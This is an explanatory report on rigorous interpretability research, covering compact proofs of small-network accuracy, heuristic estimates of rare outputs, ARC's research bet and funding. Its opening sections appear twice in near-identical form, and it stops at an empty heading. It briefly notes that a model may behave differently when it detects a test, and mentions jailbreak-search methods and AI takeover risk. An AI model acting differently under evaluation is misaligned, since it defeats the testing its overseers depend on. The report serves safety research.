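# Funding and institutional shifts in rigorous interpretability research since 2024

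## What is rigorous interpretability, and why would anyone pay for it?

Rigorous interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's internal workings well enough to prove how the network will behave, or to give a checkable quantitative estimate of its behavior. It is a demanding branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, applies a simple non-linear rule, and passes the result to the next layer, which does much the same. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. In a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the input is text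 cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a score for each token that might come next.

Engineers don't write the weights themselves but set up a training procedure, gradient descent, that adjusts them little by little until the outputs score well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. They can read every weight and activation, but these numbers are unlabeled. Early researchers looked at single neurons and found that many respond to several unrelated things, so later work looks for features, which are patterns of activation, often spread over many neurons, that stand for something recognizable. A circuit is a group of features or other components that together perform a task. In one well-known case, researchers took apart a small network that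 did modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that it used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, rather than carrying digits as a person would.

Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This definition leaves open how good the prediction has to be.

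### Levels of rigour

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The lowest level of rigour is an illustrative circuit, an informal account of what a network's parts do. Gross and colleagues inspected the weights of a network that finds the maximum of several numbers. Its attention mechanism sets how much each input position contributes to the answer, and it gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The network then copies whatever received the most attention. This account is plausible, but it does not establish how often the network departs from it.

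The next kind of explanation is a circuit that researchers have tested by intervention, which means changing something inside the network and watching the output. If the explanation above is right, the order of the four numbers should hardly matter, so Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero. Accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, whereas a large drop would have counted against the explanation. But an intervention only tests particular inputs, and a large language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try.

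At the third level, the explanation yields a numerical estimate of the network's average behaviour. Researchers calculate this mechanistic estimate layer by layer from the weights and a description of the inputs, without relying on sampled runs. One method tracks the mean, variance and higher statistics of the activations from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that this is more efficient than random sampling on simple, wide networks with random weights, which are still quite different from trained language models. Such estimates usually rely on heuristic arguments, which assume independence unless someone has shown a correlation, so they can be wrong and are open to revision. Gabriel Wu drafted one for the maximum-finding network while visiting the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit theory group, which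 shared it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

A formal proof can't make such assumptions. It must allow for the worst possible behavior from anything the explanation leaves out. The toy task has only 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, so Gross and colleagues could prove the accuracy by running all of them. They also wrote compact proofs, which use the mechanism to reduce the computation needed. One of these guaranteed an average accuracy of about 95% with about four million times less arithmetic. The gap between 95% and 99.92% comes from what the explanation missed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful one gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

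Rigorous interpretability covers the last two levels, the estimate and the proof. An estimate can be more useful than a proof, as when you have reason to trust an estimate of 99% accuracy but can only prove a floor of 30%.

### Why testing alone falls short

People usually judge a model by running it and looking at the outputs. This works well for common failures, but rare ones typically take many more runs to find.

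Suppose someone runs a model on n randomly drawn inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect.

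| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion similar queries, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the model may be far safer than it implies, but the tester cannot tell. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that sample counts look the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, because the count is almost always zero in both cases. Small rates matter at scale, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

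Three billion tests at one a second would take 95 years. Running them in parallel could be feasible, since at a cent each they would cost $30 million. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each of their tiny models, for every input distribution they studied, to get reference values. The harder problems are judging each output correctly and repeating the tests whenever a developer changes the model. Aircraft software engineers ran into the same limit on testing long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing needed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected time to the first failure was 114 years.

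Tests can still rule out fairly common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough, at the usual 5% standard, to rule out a harm that occurs once in a hundred prompts. Rarer harms are more difficult to test for. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, hardly helps to tell a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because the clean result is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. Kaur adds that skilled attackers can extract more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts, provided that their attacks succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. For harms too rare for any feasible benchmark, she wants developers to rely on some other kind of evidence.

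Better statistics are one candidate, and they are cheaper than understanding the network. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolate from the worst ten queries to much larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Forecasting up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set is a real gain, but a thousand test queries would still only support forecasts for about a million.

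It also shares the 3/n rule's assumption that future inputs resemble the tested ones. An attacker who discovers a phrase that triggers a failure can put it in every query, even if it appears in only one ordinary query in a trillion. The model may also behave differently if it detects a test. A mechanistic estimate is meant to avoid relying on this assumption. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the working rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The hope is to calculate how often a model would fail catastrophically without having observed such a failure, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

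Proofs and estimates still depend on assumptions about inputs. Gross and colleagues proved their bounds for sequences in which every number was equally likely. Nobody has an equally exact description of what people will type into a chatbot, and ARC counts real-world inputs among the problems it has barely started on. A good explanation would let researchers investigate what happens under a different set of inputs before those inputs arrive.

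### The bet

Funders of this work are betting that researchers can find explanations of the largest models that are good enough for proofs or reliable estimates, at an affordable cost and soon enough to be useful. Paul Christiano described much the same bet in *Returning to ARC* in 2026, when he came back to run the organization.

Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist. People who run computational experiments often get surprising results, such as a search algorithm that succeeds 99% of the time when they expected 1%, and in nearly every case someone eventually works out why. He sees no reason why neural networks would be different, except that they are more complex. Researchers are still far from explaining networks this well. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing the network.

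Christiano is much less sure that explanations can be found efficiently. Gradient descent found the behaviour, and the plan needs a comparable automatic search to find the explanation without much more effort. He puts the odds of that at "less than 50-50". ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified this step as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple story for why it should be feasible.

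There are two specific reasons to doubt it. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the mechanism form during training. Gross and colleagues had a more ordinary problem with small errors that their explanation did not cover and that looked like noise. A proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst way, so the guarantees could collapse even when the errors did little harm in practice.

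Heuristic estimates avoid that pessimism by presuming independence, which brings back Butler and Finelli's objection. Engineers had hoped to reach very low failure rates by running several separately written programs side by side, assuming they would fail independently, but experiments could not confirm that assumption at the rates that mattered. ARC replies that in neural networks, some structure explains every failure of independence, and that pointing out this structure will repair the estimate. This seems to me the right place to look for a disagreement, because the reply is itself part of what ARC is betting on.

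## What is rigorous interpretability, and why would anyone pay for it?

In rigorous interpretability, researchers try to explain a neural network's internal workings well enough to prove how it will behave, or to give a checkable quantitative estimate of its behavior. It is a demanding branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, applies a simple non-linear rule, and passes the result to the next layer, which does much the same. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. In a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the input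 is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a score for each token that might come next.

Engineers set up a training procedure, gradient descent, that adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs score well, rather than writing the weights themselves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms this produces. They can read every weight and activation, but nothing indicates what the numbers mean. Early researchers looked at single neurons and found that many respond to several unrelated things. Later work therefore looks for features, patterns of activation, often spread over many neurons, that stand for something recognizable. A circuit is a group of features or other components that together carry out some task. Researchers who analyzed a small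 network that did modular addition (clock arithmetic) found that it used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, instead of adding the way a person would.

Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This definition doesn't specify how good the prediction has to be.

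### Levels of rigour

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were correct 99.92% of the time on average.

The lowest level of rigour is an illustrative circuit, a story about what the parts do. Gross and colleagues inspected the weights of the network, including its attention mechanism, which sets how much each input position contributes to the answer. They found that attention gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The network then copies the number that received the most weight. This is a plausible account of how to find a maximum, but it doesn't show how often the network departs from it.

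The next step is to test a circuit by intervention, which means changing something inside the network and watching the output. If the explanation above is right, the order of the four numbers should hardly matter, so Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero. Accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the explanation passed a test it could have failed. But an intervention tests only particular inputs, and a large language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try.

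At the third level, the explanation produces a number, called a mechanistic estimate. It is calculated from the weights and a description of the inputs, working forward through the layers to the network's average behaviour without relying on sampled runs. One method tracks the mean, variance and higher statistics of the activations from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that this is more efficient than random sampling on simple, wide networks with random weights, which are quite different from trained language models. Such estimates usually rest on heuristic arguments, which assume independence where nobody has shown a correlation, so they can be wrong and may need revision. Gabriel Wu drafted one for the maximum-finding network while visiting the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit theory group, which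 shared it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

A formal proof can't rely on such assumptions. It must allow for the worst possible behavior from anything the explanation leaves out. The toy task has only 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, so Gross and colleagues could prove the model's accuracy by running it on all of them. They also wrote compact proofs, which use the mechanism to reduce the computation needed. One of these guaranteed about 95% accuracy on average with some four million times less arithmetic. That figure is lower than the 99.92% obtained by running every input because the shortcut gives a looser bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

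Rigorous interpretability includes both estimating and proving properties of a model, such as its accuracy. A proof can be less informative than an estimate. For example, a proof that a model is at least 30% accurate is less useful than a good estimate that it is 99% accurate, if there is reason to trust the estimate.

### Why testing alone falls short

People usually judge a model by running it and looking at the outputs. This works well for common failures, but the rarer a failure is, the more runs it usually takes to find.

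Suppose someone runs a model on n randomly drawn inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect.

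| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion similar queries, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The model may be far safer than this upper bound suggests, but the tester cannot tell from samples. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the sample count is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Small rates matter at the scale of deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

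Three billion tests would take 95 years at one a second, but they would be feasible in parallel, and at a cent each they would cost $30 million. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each of their tiny models, for every input distribution they studied, to get reference values. The harder problems are judging each output correctly and repeating the tests whenever the model changes. Engineers of life-critical software faced the same problem with testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing needed to verify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected time to the first failure was 114 years.

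Tests are still useful for ruling out more common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out, at the usual 5% standard, a harm that would occur once in a hundred prompts. Rarer harms are harder to assess. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, hardly helps to tell a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because the clean result is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. Kaur adds that skilled attackers can extract more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts, provided that their attacks succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. For harms too rare for any feasible benchmark, Kaur wants to rely on some other kind of evidence.

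Better statistics are one candidate, and they are cheaper than understanding the network. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolate from the ten highest estimates to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Extrapolating up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set is a real gain, but it only extends a thousand test queries to about a million.

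It also shares an assumption with the 3/n rule, that future inputs resemble the tested ones. A phrase that appears in one ordinary query in a trillion will appear in every query from an attacker who has discovered what it does. The model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Mechanistic estimates are meant to avoid relying on this assumption. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the working rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The hope is to calculate how often a model would fail catastrophically without having observed one such failure, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

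Proofs and estimates still depend on assumptions about inputs. Gross and colleagues proved their bounds for sequences in which every number was equally likely. Nobody has an equally exact description of what people will type into a chatbot, and ARC has spent little time on that problem so far. A good explanation would, however, let researchers work out what happens under a different set of inputs before those inputs arrive.

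### The bet

Funders of this work are betting that researchers can explain the largest models well enough for proofs or reliable estimates, at an affordable cost and soon enough to be useful. Paul Christiano described much the same bet in *Returning to ARC* (2026), when he came back to run the organization.

Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist. People who run computational experiments often get a surprise, such as a search algorithm that succeeds 99% of the time when they expected 1%, and in nearly every case someone eventually works out why. He expects neural networks to differ from these cases only in complexity. Current understanding falls far short of this. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but he cannot predict the rate by analysing the network.

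Christiano is much less sure that explanations can be found efficiently. Gradient descent found the behaviour, and the plan needs a comparable automatic search to find the explanation without much more effort. He puts the odds of that at "less than 50-50". ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because ARC had no simple story about why it should be feasible.

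One reason for doubt is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights in that way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, and ARC's answer is to watch the mechanism form during training. A more ordinary difficulty is that Gross and colleagues found small errors that their explanation did not cover and that looked like noise. Since a proof must cover the case where the noise combines in the worst way, the guarantees could collapse even when the noise did little harm in practice.

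Heuristic estimates avoid that pessimism by presuming independence, an assumption Butler and Finelli objected to in software engineering. Engineers had hoped to reach very low failure rates by running several separately written programs side by side and assuming they would fail independently, but experiments could not justify that assumption at such low rates. ARC replies that wherever independence fails in a neural network, some structure explains the failure, and that pointing out the structure will repair the estimate. This is part of the bet, because nobody has shown it for a large trained model.

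Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

### The field in early 2024, and who pays for it

At the start of 2024, researchers had detailed accounts of a few small networks. They had also begun to apply sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, to language models. There was much less work on proofs and estimates. Gross and colleagues released their prototype on the toy task above in June, and Wu and Hilton followed in October with work on language models of one to four layers. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues surveyed mechanistic interpretability as a whole and judged that it was still far from most of its goals.

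The organizations behind their survey are a fair sample of the field's funding sources. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, produced it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the start-up Goodfire and several universities. Philanthropic funders make grants, sometimes through public calls that name the research they want. Venture investors buy shares in interpretability companies and need those companies to earn money eventually. AI companies employ interpretability teams, who work alongside colleagues trying to release models. Governments fund research programmes, some under the name of guaranteed-safe AI, an approach in which a system runs only with a checkable proof that it meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world. Theory groups such as ARC rely mostly on outside funding, and they employ many of the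 few people who work on the hardest version of the problem.

An outsider can observe grants, funding rounds, hires, departures, cancelled calls for proposals, and organizations' stated priorities, but has to infer what those paying for the research believe about it. For example, ARC's theory team announced in January 2024 that it had paused hiring and expected to resume. The pause could have reflected a loss of confidence in the theory, or the team could have had enough people for the moment.

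How a funder spends its money depends on what it really thinks the odds of success are, but also on what success would be worth, what the work costs, and what else the money could buy. Christiano took the job at odds of about one in ten. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and he calls that an exceptional opportunity. A company that also put the odds at one in ten, but had a model to ship by the spring, could reasonably spend nothing on the work.

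## What have proofs and heuristic arguments about neural networks achieved so far?

Researchers have proved useful accuracy guarantees for networks with a few thousand weights. For some larger networks with random weights, they can also estimate the average output with less computation than sampling requires. Trained language models have been much harder to analyze.

### How a compact proof works

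Gross and colleagues trained one-layer networks with about 8,300 weights to find the largest of four numbers. Four was the longest list for which they could still run every possible input, which gave them the true accuracy to compare with their guarantees.

A compact proof consists of a mathematical argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never returns a figure above the true accuracy of any network of this design. The researchers then run the calculation on one network's weights to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. They measure a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the calculation, because the argument is short in comparison. A calculation that always returns 0% is very short, but its guarantee is useless, though true. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

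Knowing the mechanism makes an intermediate approach possible. The network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, Gross and colleagues could prove that the network gets a list right whenever it gets certain simpler lists right. The simpler lists keep the original's maximum and last number, and contain at most one other number from it. For [12, 40, 7, 25], they include [12, 40, 12, 25] and [7, 40, 7, 25]. The calculation checks only these simpler lists, assumes the least favourable order, and reuses intermediate results. If one of the simpler lists fails, the proof has to count the original as a failure, even if the network gets it right. This lowers the proven accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

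Shorter proofs simplify further by grouping together all numbers well below the maximum and assuming the worst case among them, or by replacing a weight matrix with a simpler approximation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the table gives average results for some of them.

| What the calculation relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
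| Lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Small numbers grouped together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same grouping, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Grouping plus simplified matrices | 61.0% | 2 million |
| The same simplified matrices, with a cruder bound on the error | 0.0003% | 4 million |

The averaging trick shows how an explanation helps with a proof. Suppose a score is the sum f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the proof needs its lowest possible value. The quick method adds the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g, but these may require different values of y, which is impossible in the network. If g barely depends on z, the researchers can average g over z and move that average into the first term, so that almost everything involving y is minimized together. They knew which quantities barely vary because they had studied the mechanism. The trick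 doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

The researchers also counted how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. A proof that runs the network on every input leaves about a billion, while the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 16,000. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. In the average network, one pattern in the attention matrix, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Networks in which this pattern was more dominant tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same type, though the relationship was moderate and accounted for about 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

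### The errors that compound

The main obstacle was noise-like errors that the explanation did not cover. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention calculation separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

A hundred errors of size one, with random signs, typically add up to about ten, but in the worst case they add up to a hundred. A deep network passes the result on to further layers, where the same thing can happen again. To rule out the worst case, a proof must show why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, human-readable reason exists.

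Gross and colleagues checked their method on another 604 networks trained on lists of different lengths. The original networks lack several components of a normal language model, including the layers that sit between attention steps and do much of the computation. Gross and colleagues left those components to future work, and suggested that typical-case heuristic guarantees might avoid the compounding errors. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later works that use compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

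### Why ARC settled for less than proof

ARC funded the compact-proofs experiment, but two years earlier it had started to look for something weaker than proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) draws on how mathematicians reason about unproved statements. For example, most mathematicians expect that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved it, but primes become rarer at a known rate, and if neighbouring numbers are prime more or less independently, the pairs should never run out.

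The same presumption of independence can apply to a network. Suppose that it behaves dangerously only if events A and B both occur, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The probability that both occur is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B),

where the last term, the covariance, measures how much the events tend to occur together. With no known connection between the events, the first estimate sets the covariance to zero and gives 0.02. Now suppose someone examines the weights and finds that both events depend on the same feature, which produces a covariance of 0.03. The estimate rises to 0.05, so B accompanies A half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Another discovery could lower it again.

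A proof that starts from the same two probabilities can show only that the answer lies between 0 and 0.1. This bound is safer, but it would be the same whether the danger was negligible or occurred every time A did. A heuristic argument only has to account for the connections that matter.

But a heuristic argument can mislead. For instance, someone who wanted a low estimate could point out only the correlations that lower it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Their main open problem is whether any such procedure could accept all the intuitively good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a partial test, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts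 that the next argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, also proposed surprise accounting as a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. An explanation's score is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once one accepts it, and lower scores are better.

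If a small circuit outputs 1 on all 64 of its possible inputs, someone who treats each output as a coin flip faces 64 bits of surprise. Suppose two of its wires always carry opposite values, which guarantees an output of 1, and pointing this out takes 6 bits. The total length of the explanation plus the remaining surprise then falls to 6 bits. Listing the 64 outputs also removes the surprise, but the list itself takes 64 bits, so the total doesn't fall. The score therefore penalizes an explanation that only restates the behaviour.

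### Estimating rare outputs

Low-probability estimation gave ARC a practical test for these ideas. Wu and Hilton used three language models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight types of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, they estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top-scoring next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

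Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the target output is more common. They weighted each input that produced the output by its original probability divided by its probability in the new distribution, so an input made a thousand times more common counted a thousandth as much. One method adjusted each position in the input separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, using a technique adapted from a program that searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The random walk worked better on larger models, probably because their output depends more on how tokens interact.

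Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find an input that triggers the target. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works as follows:

1. Run n random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Split each activation into two parts, a and b, chosen so that they are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Presume that the parts are independent, and combine every a with every b to get n² synthetic activations.
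4. Count the fraction of these that would produce the target.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to detect events with a one-in-a-billion chance. A simpler baseline fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7, so missing a danger is penalized more heavily than a false alarm. Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve method. The bell curve method was barely better than always guessing the same number.

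This result was disappointing for the presumption of independence, but Wu and Hilton give two reasons to continue. First, importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash (a scrambled summary of its input), nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it would be easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. Second, training a model to reduce an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, while using activation extrapolation could reduce the risk of failures for which nobody has found an example.

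Later work has found weaknesses in both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns an estimate of zero. Splitting activations into uncorrelated parts does not make the parts independent, and extreme values in language-model activations mostly lead to overestimates for rare events. The paper breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, six steps, each with a conditional probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million.

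Wu and Hilton's experiment tests a much simpler case than the failures people worry about. It deals with a single output token, which a developer could block, whereas a model would need many tokens to write and carry out a dangerous plan. The tokens in the experiment's inputs are also independent of one another.

### Competing with random sampling

The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then moved from language models to simpler networks. In 2025 ARC also adopted a clearer standard for success, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling when given a suitable explanation of the particular network.

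Averaging a network's outputs over 1/ε² sampled inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator has to achieve the same error in roughly the same time, using an explanation not much longer than the list of weights. If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the estimator's typical error can then be at most about 0.005.

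The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not defined formally. Suppose a simple argument from the weights gives an estimate of zero for the network's average output, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because the 100 observed outputs change its estimate only for those inputs. It could return 1 only if it were given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

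ARC is optimistic because it thinks a large enough discrepancy must have a cause. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 random samples could detect the difference. If the cause is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, an explanation can include that fact. If only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator can then check the 1,024 cases itself.

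An explanation could just state the answer. ARC's final version of the principle prevents this by testing the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for a short explanation to list the answers. The explanation is input for an algorithm, and may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first solved a geometric problem, which was to estimate the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of all k given random directions. This probability is the average of a product of k yes-or-no functions. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one function at a time, and after each step replaces the running product with its best approximation by a simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly. ARC has since described the method as a fairly general one for averages of random products. It also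 works for the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and for the permanent of a random matrix, a relative of the determinant.

The most complete result is for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, statistics that begin with the means and covariances. The higher cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm updates the cumulants with an exact formula at each multiplication by a weight matrix and approximates them with a truncated series at each non-linear step.

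ARC proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used more standard ones. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC expects it to beat sampling again in wider networks, but doesn't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, so they largely exclude the overhead that takes up most of the current code's running time.

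The method's results on rare events matter more for safety. ARC changed the networks so that the output was the probability of crossing a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities of roughly two in a million, a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695, with a relative error below 30%. At that probability, sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero. ARC's method outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

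The guarantees for random weights don't apply to trained networks, because training adds structure. When ARC used its estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. The estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

ARC has also studied two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Tracking the low-order cumulants may fail for these networks because training can make the higher-order ones large. ARC's alternative is to approximate the network by a polynomial and record the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation, perhaps during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. By late 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, but was still looking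 for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

### How far this is from a language model

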